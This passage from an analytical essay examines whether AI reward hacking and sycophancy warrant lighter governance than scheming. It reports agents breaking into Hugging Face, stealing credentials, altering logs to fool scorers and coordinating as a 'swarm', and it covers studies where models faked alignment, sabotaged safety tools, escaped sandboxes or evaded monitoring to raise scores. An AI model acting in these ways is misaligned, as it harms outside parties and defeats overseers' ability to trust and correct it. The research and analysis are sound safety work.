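The strongest case for this view is that scheming would be harder to guard against. A schemer would study each safeguard and look for a way past it. It might behave well whenever it thought someone was watching, so a good record would be little evidence that it was safe. Guarding against it could mean treating the system as an untrusted insider or halting its use, and both are expensive. But if a coding agent deletes a failing test because deletion once earned a reward, fixing the reward and checking the agent's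 work may be enough. Treating that agent as an enemy would waste effort that developers could spend on real opponents.

### Whether a trained aim is the system's own

Premise 1 contrasts what training rewarded with what the system itself was after. OpenAI's records give good support to the first half as an account of where the behavior came from. But training is also the obvious source of an AI system's aims. If a model schemed to stay in service, that aim would also have come from training, for instance because training had rewarded power-seeking along with other behavior. Astral Codex Ten argues more generally that companies train agents to succeed at tasks, which can produce a drive to finish the task at hand, repeat whatever worked before, and gain abilities that help with any kind of task. An origin in training therefore doesn't distinguish reward hacking from scheming.

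The same is true of people. We may blame a boy less for picking pockets if his family raised him to do it, because he did not choose his upbringing. But he still wants to steal, and the people around him should still guard against it.

Defenders of premise 1 could instead follow Hilbert and count an aim as a system's own only if it owes nothing to human input. By that standard, no current AI system has aims of its own, so premise 1 is true of scheming as well and gives no reason to treat scheming differently. By a functional standard, many of the July agents had aims. They kept at their projects for days and changed methods when one failed. They were also aware of the limits they were crossing. One agent reasoned that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and then added, "Yet goal solution." Others read the same message board and refused to join in, one of them because the activity was "clearly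 unethical". Premise 1 is more convincing for behavior that is only a habit, such as reflexive agreement with whatever a user says, which may involve no aim at all.

Calvin and prinz's distinction improves on premise 1 because it depends on what the system was pursuing instead of where the pursuit came from. Some later evidence supports them. METR describes an agent that had planned a risky trick to learn about the scorer. The agent estimated that the flag it already had was more than 90% likely to be right, decided the trick was not worth the risk to its score, and removed the trick. It stopped once its score seemed secure, which is roughly what Ward and colleagues' test for intention would predict of an agent that tampers for the sake of its score.

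But the label "means-misaligned" depends on how we describe the assignment. If OpenAI told the agents to pass ExploitGym, they pursued that goal by forbidden means. If it told them to attack a certain program through a certain flaw, many of them gave up on the assignment. They concluded that it was impossible and tried to get the scorer to record a success anyway. The instructions fit the second description better. One could reply that any cheating can be described as pursuing a new goal, and that a student who copies an essay still wants a good grade, like everyone else. That seems fair, but it makes the difference between means and ends a matter of degree.

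The agents that helped each other are harder to fit under the label. METR found agents that risked failing their own tasks, or ended their runs early, to gather information for the rest. Organizers sought out agents with little of their budget left and pressed them to volunteer. OpenAI describes agents that stopped considering their own task and collected access and credentials because these might be useful to the "swarm", as they called it. Nobody had assigned them that goal. It may have been an extension of their training in teamwork, or they may have mistaken messages from other agents for instructions. Either explanation traces the behavior to training and would satisfy premise 1. Yet some of these agents were doing what Calvin and prinz had said they were not, which was to pursue something other than the task they were given. (Calvin and prinz were writing in July and could not have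 known this.)

Premise 1 could also mean that an aim is the system's own, in the sense that should frighten us, when it concerns the system's long-term survival or power. Most of what METR saw doesn't fit that description, because the agents were mostly trying to get a passing score. This is probably what people mean when they call the incident "only" reward hacking. But the reason to care whether a system aims at survival or power is that such a system would be likely to act in worse ways and resist correction. That comparison is already in premises 2 and 3, and it is a prediction about behavior that researchers can test.

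### Less blame and less danger

The absence of bad intent usually reduces the blame someone deserves for what they did, but danger is a separate matter that depends on what is likely to happen and how bad it would be. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the cybersecurity expert Marcus Hutchins points out that the legal question is whether someone *knowingly* hacked a website, and that OpenAI may not have intended to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI's intent matters for whether a court should convict anyone, but it has no bearing on whether the same agents would do it again.

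With people, blame and danger often go together, which may be why it is so easy to infer one from the other. Someone who knocks you over by tripping will probably not do it again, but someone who wants to hurt you will try again, so a person's intentions are good evidence of what to expect. The July agents don't fit this pattern. As far as anyone can tell, they were not trying to hurt Hugging Face, but they were trying to get something it appeared to have. They tried other ways in when one failed, and this persistence mattered more to Hugging Face than their motive did.

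Newport infers from the absence of malice that there was little danger, reassuring ordinary readers that "Nothing fundamentally surprising or scary happened." His better reason is that experts already knew how unpredictable these systems were, and a known hazard should be easier to control. But the leaders who handled the outage in July did not realize how significant the agents' messaging was, even though an internal OpenAI team had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May.

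Premise 1 therefore does little to support the conclusion directly. If reward hacking stays near the task, does less harm, and can be fixed, those are good reasons for lighter governance whether or not the system has aims of its own. If those claims are false, the behavior's origin in training doesn't justify lighter governance. Premise 1 could still be a clue that reward hacking stays near the task, since perhaps behavior that training rewarded on one kind of task tends to stay with that kind of task. But that is a claim about how training works, and it needs evidence.

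Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion does not follow unless we also consider how often each behavior occurs. Suppose a typical case of reward hacking does a hundredth of the damage of a typical case of scheming, but reward hacking happens a thousand times as often. It would then do ten times as much damage in total. A regulator who gave each case a light response might well judge every case correctly and still do too little about the total damage.

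"Lighter" treatment could mean a smaller penalty or looser containment. Few people want to punish a model, and a company that caused harm by accident may deserve a smaller penalty than one that meant to. But a reason for a smaller penalty isn't necessarily a reason for looser containment. OpenAI concluded that its agents had been reward hacking, and it still locked away the research model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and began to require chain-of-thought monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or evaluation.

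### What would support the other premises

Premise 2 is that the behavior stays near the task, where "near" could refer to purpose or to effects. The July agents mostly stayed near their task in purpose, but their effects reached into the systems of companies that had nothing to do with the test. To support the premise in the sense that matters for safety, researchers would have to reward a model for cheating on one kind of task and then see how it behaves on others, including ones where it could sabotage work or deceive people.

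The other half of premise 2 concerns correction. Bradley thought it significant that the models had not fought back, though few of them had a chance to. METR found that many of the agents on the board, including all the most important organizers of the attack, stopped at about the same time early on July 12. Something outside had probably ended their runs, a day before Hugging Face locked out the rest. Some of the remaining agents noticed that their access no longer worked, and they waited or told the others. That is mild evidence for Bradley's view. A proper test would give such agents a real opportunity to avoid correction and count how many took it.

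In at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts, an agent altered its own records to make it look as if it had run one command when it had run another. All the cases that the investigators found were small trials meant to fool the automated scorer. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". Cotra replies in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the same techniques would alter the records that human reviewers read, so agents would only have to change their target to deceive humans. The finding about motives is also less secure than it sounds, because the investigators had too much text to read themselves and gave most of the work to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They warn that its summaries may have been too charitable.

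Premise 3 requires comparing how often harms from each cause happen and how bad they are. This is hard because reward hacking and sycophancy have a long record, while the worst harms feared from scheming are still hypothetical. The July incident is ambiguous evidence. The agents took private data from another company, but OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data, and nobody has described lasting damage on the scale that the agents' access would have allowed. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* warns against taking comfort from this. In a reply to the economist Tyler Cowen, it compares the incident to a mild cough that turns out to be the first symptom of cancer. The comparison is a good one if the abilities behind the incident keep growing, as they have so far, though it would be weaker if developers' control over their systems grew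 just as quickly.

Bradley and OpenAI have some evidence on premise 4. OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed, but its review after the incident found others it had missed, which had continued to earn rewards. The repairs in early July closed certain routes through the package server but didn't change the agents' training, and within days agents had found other routes. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, argues that better safeguards won't be enough and that developers have to fix the training itself, but adds that "we do not know how to do that."

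OpenAI is now trying to repair the cause by building training tasks that reward models for recognizing when a task is broken, and for stopping or asking for help. To show that this worked, it would need to find less cheating on tasks unlike those used for the repair, and to rule out that the models had only learned to cheat where nobody checks. Someone outside OpenAI would also have to examine its diagnosis. METR's investigation did not, because its agreement with OpenAI excluded how the behavior arose in training and how to fix it. Before that investigation began, METR had called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

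## Whether reward hacking stays narrow

If the wholesaler keeps using an agent that emptied the hospital's records to clear a check, it assumes the agent won't do anything much worse elsewhere. Researchers have tested such assumptions by rewarding models for cheating on some tasks and observing them on others. The results depend on what counts as worse. A model might cheat on new tasks that also have a score, do more serious harm to get the score, or deceive people and pursue its own aims when there is no score to get. The last of these is what people fear from scheming.

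### From flattery to tampering

In an early experiment of this kind, Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) gave a language model a series of tasks that offered increasingly serious ways to cheat, and trained it on all but the last. In the first task, the model could earn reward through sycophancy, by echoing a user's political views. In a later one, it could alter a checklist to make unfinished work look finished. The last task, used only for testing, let the model see a version of its own code and edit the part that calculated its reward.

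The model tampered with its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials and hid the tampering in seven of them. A model trained only to be helpful never tampered in 100,000 trials. Training away the sycophancy made tampering much rarer but did not stop it, and general harmlessness training made no significant difference. A developer who had noticed and fixed the sycophancy would therefore still have had a model that sometimes tampered with its reward.

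The researchers made tampering easier than usual by deliberately rewarding dishonesty, telling the model that it was in training, and giving it a private scratchpad for planning. Anthropic made no claim about how models then in use would behave. The experiment showed that mild gaming could lead to serious gaming, but not that this was likely.

### Coding tasks with known loopholes

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published an experiment that used coding tasks from the company's real training. They first made sure the model knew how to cheat. According to *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), the Anthropic team described the hacks in the prompt in one version of the experiment, and in the other trained the model on invented articles and blog posts about them. The team then used reinforcement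 learning to train the model on tasks that three hacks could beat. The model could return an object that counts as equal to anything, so every comparison with the right answer succeeded. It could also end the program with a success code before the tests ran, or add a file that changed the test report to "passed".

The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes a model that learned to cheat and then also cooperated with imaginary criminals and pretended to be aligned. When asked about its goals, it reasoned privately that it wanted to hack Anthropic's servers and that admitting this would get it shut down, so it made up a harmless answer. When the researchers asked it to help write code for their own safety study, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment. It had not been trained to do any of these things. Standard training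 with human feedback then made it behave well in conversation, but it remained misaligned on coding tasks.

Hiding a goal to avoid shutdown is close to scheming, so if these results hold generally, reward hacking does not stay confined to the task where it was learned, and premise 2 is badly wrong.

This experiment is easy to confuse with one by Betley and colleagues, in which the models' outputs included the claim that humans should be enslaved. Yudelson and Ivanov (2026) point out the difference in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*. Betley and colleagues trained their models to imitate examples of insecure code. No grader was involved, so the models had no reward to hack, and the result provides little evidence about what happens when a model learns to cheat for reward.

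Two groups have tried to reproduce MacDiarmid and colleagues' result in models that anyone can download. Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, used the same three hacks on four models. Most of their training runs produced consistent cheating, but misalignment was patchy. Among the runs they list, the average misalignment rate across their tests ranged from about 2% to 15%. Much of it came from a single test, "frame colleague", which one small model failed 65% of the time, though its average across all the tests was 12.8%.

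Golechha and colleagues also found reasons to doubt that cheating was the only cause of the misalignment. In two of the four models, misalignment rose after training on documents about the hacks, before reinforcement learning began. They had to replace the original grading, which suited Anthropic's models but counted gibberish and replies such as "I do not have goals" from smaller models as misaligned.

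Yudelson and Ivanov removed the hints altogether. They trained two open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B, on a more varied set of coding tasks and let them find the loopholes themselves. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before it began. On one set of tasks, designed so that no single trick would always work, it replaced the program that runs commands with a dummy that always reported success. After training, both models cheated more often on new tasks, including a chess match against a strong engine. But the cheating carried over unevenly, and on unfamiliar tasks the models often gave up after trying the first exploit they thought of.

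These models scored about zero on MacDiarmid and colleagues' six misalignment tests, except on one that Kimi had sometimes failed even before the training. Both models do become broadly misaligned if researchers train them on insecure code. Yudelson and Ivanov think their models learned a set of tricks rather than a new character. They suspect that the documents in the earlier studies may have taught models to associate hacking with a malicious personality. They acknowledge that they may not have trained their models for long enough, and that nearly all their tasks were software engineering.

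The claim that cheating makes a model hostile has strong support from one company's models and weak support elsewhere, but a model can do serious harm without being hostile.

### Eighty flawed environments

Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, ran a much larger experiment at Anthropic. They gave a model the size of Claude Opus extensive reinforcement learning on 80 environments (tasks with their tools and graders) that they knew to be hackable. The environments came from Anthropic's real training, so the result is a plausible guide to what the company might have produced if it had put little effort into finding hackable environments. They called the model Hacker-Opus.

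They tested Hacker-Opus in simulations of recent security incidents. In one, the prompt said that the model had access to the real internet and that nothing outside the exercise was a legitimate target. It attacked outside systems anyway, even after describing them as real. In a simulation of the Hugging Face break-in, it attacked the package manager, stole credentials, moved from machine to machine, and tried to fetch the answer key and hijack the grader. A third simulation included notes from an earlier agent that had considered uploading a malicious dataset to Hugging Face but decided against it on ethical grounds. Hacker-Opus saw the notes, checked that the site appeared to be real, and attacked it.

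The behavior extended beyond hacking exercises. Hacker-Opus was willing to tamper with its own reward function. To satisfy a grader, it gave advice on making bioweapons. It also repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring so it could cheat on a task. Its chain of thought expressed a strong desire to satisfy the grader or get a high score.

Hacker-Opus appeared aligned when a test had no obvious grader or when misbehavior would earn no reward. Qi and colleagues found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research, or gain reward beyond the current *episode*, meaning one attempt at a task. Its aim was therefore as narrow as defenders of premise 2 would expect, but the range of things it was willing to do for that aim was wider.

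The researchers' starting model never made an unauthorized attack in these simulations. This suggests that the training caused the attacks, but comparing the model before and after training cannot separate the effect of rewarded cheating from the effect of much more reinforcement learning.

In an assessment of its own security incidents, Anthropic describes a test based on a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack, with easy exploits so that the result would depend on willingness rather than skill. The model had to find a flag, which it could get only by taking over a package manager, uploading a malicious dataset to a simulated Hugging Face, and using a leaked token to read private data. Anthropic had trained a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 to hack, and this variant attacked the simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs (margin of error about 26% to 52%). Eight other Claude models never did.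 Those eight had also been through reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning alone does not explain the attacks. However, they may differ from the variant in ways other than the training to hack, and Anthropic concludes only that frequent reward hacking in training "might raise the risk".

The eight zeros do not mean that those models were safe in general. Anthropic tested the same models in two other simulations. One was a hacking exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted targets, and the other was ordinary technical work that the model could not finish without breaking out of its sandbox. The table gives the results for four of the models.

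| Model | Severely harmful act in the hacking exercise | Attempted sandbox escape | Attack on simulated Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0% |

An automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behavior, so these rates are probably higher than they would be in normal use. The models also often reasoned, correctly, that the hacking exercise was a simulation. But the models rank differently from one column to the next. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave its sandbox, yet it did something severely harmful in a third of the hacking exercises. Anthropic suspects that reward hacking is the main cause of the escapes, but has not confirmed it.

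Cheating is also common in models that nobody has deliberately trained to hack. In July 2026, UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model it examined had sometimes tried to cheat on AISI's cybersecurity tests. AISI defines cheating as taking a shortcut that is outside the task's scope or against its rules, whether or not the model meant to deceive anyone. Some models searched the internet for solutions, while others attacked systems other than the target, including the ones they were running on. When a configuration error made one task impossible, the model working on it ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems and set off a security alert.

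When UK AISI asked the models about their cheating, the models called it wrong less than half the time. Their chains of thought often did not discuss it. AISI's AI monitor misses some cases, so the true rates may be higher. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less than less capable ones. AISI takes this as a sign that training methods matter more than ability. The damage from each attempt could still grow with ability, because a stronger model can find more harmful shortcuts.

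### Measuring what a model is after

Two models can cheat in the same way, one out of habit and the other because it is seeking reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the second. A version of an OpenAI model had to produce a random odd number, but the prompt also contained what looked like stray data from a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number, and answered 4.

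To measure this tendency, Højmark and colleagues change what a model believes about its grader and see whether its behavior follows. They make two copies of the model and train each on a collection of invented papers, news stories and textbooks. The first copy's documents imply that graders reward one way of writing a loop in Python, called a list comprehension, while users prefer the ordinary for-loop. The second copy's documents reverse the two preferences. The measure is:

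grader gap = rate of comprehensions in the first copy − rate of comprehensions in the second

Suppose the first copy uses comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%. The gap is 50 points in the grader's favor. A model that followed users instead would have a negative gap, and one that ignored both would have a gap near zero. The opposing preference is needed because a model that read only about the grader's preference might assume that users shared it, or might use comprehensions because it had read so much about them.

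The researchers applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run without safety training. The gap tended to grow as reinforcement learning continued. It stayed near zero when the documents set users against the company's leadership, with no grader involved, so the model was not just becoming more obedient to everyone.

The same pattern appeared in tests of honesty. In one, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then could not finish its task without it. Whether the late version kept its promise depended heavily on whether it believed graders rewarded honesty or finishing the task. This belief affected the early version much less. A model like the late one could pass an honesty test because it had guessed that the test was for honesty.

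To check the measure, Højmark and colleagues applied it to two models that Redwood Research had trained to hack. In the model based on GPT-OSS 120B, the gap rose from 33 points to 86. The gap changed much less in the model based on Kimi K2.5, which matched Redwood's impression of how deeply each had learned to hack. Yudelson and Ivanov used the same two base models. If they also tested the same hacking models, which seems likely, a model can become very sensitive to what its grader rewards and still score about zero on tests for hostility. Hacker-Opus also fits this description.

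The trend may not hold for every training run. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce it with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. Olmo's training differs from o3's in many ways, and we cannot tell from one failed replication which differences matter.

The variety of the training tasks could be one such difference. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 training attempts. If there are ten kinds of task, a habit that works on only one kind gets about 1,000 chances to earn a reward. If there are 1,000 kinds, it gets about ten. The strategy of working out what the grader rewards and doing it can earn a reward in all 10,000 attempts either way. Variety therefore weakens each narrow habit but not the general strategy.

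*Physics of RL* develops this idea in a simple mathematical model, where enough variety lets reward-seeking reasoning dominate by the end of training even if it is very rare at first. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a more general framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking. The paper tests the framework on several models and training setups. Whether variety has made any deployed model a reward-seeker is a separate question.

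Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that variety might have the opposite effect, because a model that learns many different tricks may never develop a self-concept as "a reward hacker". Both ideas could be right, since variety could make a model more likely to seek reward and less likely to adopt a villain's personality. If so, premise 2 would become less reliable as developers add more kinds of task, even if they never saw the hostility that MacDiarmid and colleagues reported.

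### The same cheating, with permission

Since developers cannot find every loophole, some have tried to limit what a model learns from the ones they miss. Their method is called *inoculation prompting*. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes it for training on example answers, but the procedure is much the same for reinforcement learning:

1. The developer identifies a bad behavior that the training is likely to teach, such as writing code that works only on the supplied test.
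2. The developer writes several instructions that ask for this behavior, tries them on the model before training, and picks the one that produces the behavior most often.
3. The developer adds that instruction to the training prompts and trains the model as usual.
4. When the model goes into use, the developer removes the instruction or replaces it with one that forbids the behavior.

Asking a model to cheat during training may make it less likely to cheat later, because the prompt changes what the model learns from a reward. If the prompt forbids cheating but the grader rewards it, training reinforces disobedience as well as cheating. If the prompt allows cheating, a model that makes the same edit to the same test file is following instructions. Training is then less likely to teach it to break rules in general, and it should stop cheating when the instruction is removed.

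According to The Decoder, prompts that strictly warned against hacking led to the most misalignment in MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiment, while prompts that encouraged hacking greatly reduced sabotage and deception. Anthropic now uses this method in training Claude, as a backstop for hacks it fails to detect.

The open-model studies are less encouraging. Golechha and colleagues tried six wordings on one small model, and misalignment was highest with the inoculation prompts on two of their tests. But they used a setting that they later found tends to reduce misalignment, so the experiment was not a good test of the method. Yudelson and Ivanov tried the reverse and, partway through training, began warning their model that hacking was unsafe and completely unacceptable. The cheating dipped briefly and recovered, and no wider misalignment followed. The model's reasoning never mentioned the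 warning, so perhaps the wording has an effect only when a model takes it into account.

The method can also leave the unwanted trait in place. A second paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), examined models that researchers had trained on insecure code with a prompt describing them as malicious and evil. These models behaved well under ordinary prompts, but the prompt "You are evil" brought the bad behavior back fairly easily, and even a prompt about writing secure code brought out some of it. An outsider who could change the prompt might be able to bring it out too.

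If the Anthropic result is right, behavior alone does not predict what a model will do next. Two models could cheat on the same coding tests with the same three hacks. The one that had permission during training would mostly do nothing worse, while the one that had learned to cheat against instructions might go on to sabotage a safety study. This is a good reason to investigate mechanisms, but it does not support treating reward hacking lightly as a class, because a regulator who knew only that a model was reward hacking could not tell which kind it was.

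### Safer than a schemer, at first

Still, Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* gives detailed reasons to think that a model that only wants a good score is less dangerous than a schemer. It uses the term *fitness-seeker* for any system whose main motive is to do well in training and evaluation. Such a system might want a high reward on the current task, or it might want developers to keep using it.

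First, most fitness-seekers have modest goals. Developers can easily give them what they seek, so they have less reason to take it by force. Second, each running copy seeks a high score only for itself. It would readily report another copy for a reward, which makes it easier to use copies of a model to monitor each other. Finally, fitness-seekers are noticeable, because a system that pursues only the current task can't wait years for the right moment to misbehave.

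The evidence for these points is mixed. Hacker-Opus showed the expected lack of ambition. But the agents that attacked the real Hugging Face cooperated in their hundreds, sometimes to the detriment of their own tasks, so selfishness can't be relied on. It is also doubtful that the misbehavior would be noticed. Qi and colleagues warn that it was very hard to tell from normal alignment tests that Hacker-Opus was misaligned, even though they knew how it had been trained, which ordinary evaluators would not. Redwood Research expects developers to notice misbehavior at first, but thinks they may never see anything bad enough to make them slow down.

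It then describes four ways fitness-seekers could cause people to lose control of AI. The most immediate is that they do work that looks better than it is. This matters most in AI safety research, where quality is hard to check, and developers could end up relying on safety plans that only look sound. There is already some evidence for this, including another Redwood post's report that current models oversell their work.

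The second danger is that their motives may change during use. One copy might adopt a long-term goal, perhaps because someone gave it a very ambitious task, and pass it to other copies through shared notes or memory. Only one copy would need to do this for the goal to spread. The third is that anyone who can offer a reward, including hostile people and other AI systems as well as the developer, can manipulate a system that is easy to satisfy. Lastly, a sufficiently capable fitness-seeker might decide that taking control was the most reliable way to secure its score, even though the score itself was a modest goal.

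Redwood Research calls the analysis speculative, and there is less evidence for each successive step. No one has observed a model taking over anything larger than a set of servers to raise its score. But the argument doesn't require a reward-seeker to hate people or to have wanted power from the start.

Trying to fix a reward-seeker could also make matters worse. If developers train against the cheating they notice, the model may stop cheating or may cheat where they don't look. Repeated rounds of this training would favor models motivated to appear safe for long enough to stay in use, which are hard to distinguish from schemers. Redwood considers inoculation prompting a promising way to avoid this, and suggests combining it with a smaller amount of training, without permission to cheat, on tasks whose grading the developers trust.

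Safeguards designed for a hostile model will also restrain a reward-seeker, though they won't improve its sloppy work. A developer who chooses weaker safeguards because a model seeks only reward has to establish that this is true and keep checking while the model is in use.

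## How much harm sycophancy does without any plan

Premise 3 of the argument for lighter governance was that reward hacking and sycophancy do less harm than scheming would. Sycophancy is a good test of this premise because hundreds of millions of people already use chatbots that tend to agree with them, so researchers can measure some of the effects.

### How raters' approval becomes flattery

Developers who train a chatbot on people's preferences usually work in two stages. Raters first compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and the developer uses their choices to train a *reward model*, a second AI model that scores answers. The reward model then serves as the grader in reinforcement learning. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, trace how a bias among the raters passes through both stages. (RLHF stands for reinforcement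 learning from human feedback.)

The bias need not favor either side of any debate. Raters may prefer answers that support whatever the user seems to believe, perhaps because a correction feels unkind or because they share the user's mistake. The reward model then learns to score agreement above correction. In an idealized version of the second stage, training changes the probability of each answer as follows:

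new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β measures how hard the training pushes for reward. Suppose that before this stage a chatbot agrees with a certain false belief in 20% of its answers and corrects it in the rest, and that raters choose agreement over correction 60% of the time. With the usual method of turning choices into scores, each unit of β multiplies the odds of agreement by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. The chatbot will agree in 27% of its answers if β is 1, 65% if β is 5, and 94% if β is 10, so a mild preference among raters can produce a chatbot that almost always agrees.

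Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favor agreement by adding a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers made sycophancy more common on those prompts and rarer on the rest, so training on preferences doesn't have to produce flattery. A developer could lower the reward for answers that endorse a false belief, but this requires a reliable way to detect endorsement.

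### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A few days earlier, its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* had attributed the mistake to too much focus on short-term feedback.

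Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests, which generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on releases tracked sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mostly checked for direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. That trial was poorly suited to finding sycophancy because it measured users' approval, which the training had just been pushing up. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the users' reactions. It later called this the wrong decision.

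By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It also promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let such problems block a release.

The quick reversal supports premise 4, that developers can identify and repair such behavior. But OpenAI had only restored an earlier version of GPT-4o, and its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in that model for some time. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) offers better evidence of lasting improvement. It cites results from SpiralBench, a set of simulated 20-turn conversations on subjects such as conspiracies and AI consciousness, in which GPT-5 was much less sycophantic than GPT-4o and challenged users more. GPT-5 also graded the conversations, however, and may have favored its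 own style.

### What agreement does to people's judgment

Sycophancy is common outside that one update. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that eleven leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, using only posts where the community had decided that the poster was in the wrong. The models took the poster's side in 51% of these cases.

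In one experiment, 800 participants each discussed a real conflict from their own life with a chatbot. Those who got a sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about 25% more "in the right" than those who got a non-sycophantic one. They were also about 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. Participants still trusted the sycophantic answers more. The effects were larger in two experiments with imagined conflicts, and the three experiments had 2,405 participants in total. The study measured what people intended to do after one conversation, so some may have apologized anyway.

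Longer use has produced smaller effects. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week experiment with 1,364 people, most of whom discussed personal matters with a chatbot every other day. By the end, users of a sycophantic chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than users of a neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people, and the experiment found no significant effect on intellectual humility.

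Sycophancy can also keep people from finding out that they are wrong. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) gave 557 people the example 2, 4, 6 and asked them to discover the rule behind it, which was that all three numbers had to be even. Someone who guesses "numbers that go up by two" and then sees 8, 10, 12 will feel more confident without learning anything, because that example fits both rules. When the chatbot showed random sets of even numbers, 29.5% of participants found the rule. With an ordinary GPT-5.1 chatbot, only 5.9% did, though participants' confidence rose. With a chatbot told to be enthusiastic and flattering, 11.8% found the rule, no worse than with the ordinary one, which suggests that the choice of examples did more harm than the praise.

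There is also strong evidence on the other side. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people a selection from 30 decision tasks, such as investing money, forecasting the stock market and sharing money with a stranger. Participants first stated which way they were leaning, then either talked to a chatbot or decided without one. The chatbot was clearly sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for the participant's leaning than against it. Yet talking to it pulled people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations (about a fifth of the typical spread in people's choices). It also made them more accurate on tasks that had a correct answer. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82.3% had expected the chatbot to push people further apart.

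Conlon and Schwardmann think the useful information in the chatbot's answers outweighed the flattery. When they made the chatbot more sycophantic, it brought people together less, so the flattery was doing some harm. A flattering chatbot can therefore be better than no chatbot but worse than an honest one. This is compatible with the other experiments, because they mostly compared a sycophantic chatbot with a more balanced one rather than with no chatbot.

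For the average user, then, the harm looks modest. But an experiment with 1,500 people will almost certainly miss an injury that happens to one user in a million, so we need other evidence about the worst cases.

### Delusions that grow in conversation

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied the logs of 19 people whose chatbot use had reportedly harmed them psychologically. An AI model labeled the 391,562 messages, and the researchers spot-checked the labels. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged those thoughts in a third of cases.

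The chatbots did more than echo what users had told them. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026), a statistical analysis of such conversations, found that chatbots endorsed delusions in 28.6% of their messages, and users did so in 15.3% of theirs. A model in which each side influenced the other fit the conversations better than one in which only the user influenced the chatbot. The study can't show how the same people would have fared without a chatbot. It also can't show how often such harm happens, because the 19 participants came forward, or had relatives who did, after something had gone wrong.

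People who reason well may also be susceptible to sycophancy. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) shows with a formal model that even someone who updates their beliefs perfectly in response to evidence can become confident of something outlandish. Restricting the chatbot to true statements reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it, because the chatbot can still mislead people by selecting the true statements they will like. The paper adds that the Human Line Project, a support group, has documented almost 300 cases of delusional spiraling, though nobody knows what share of all cases that is.

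### What the death suits allege

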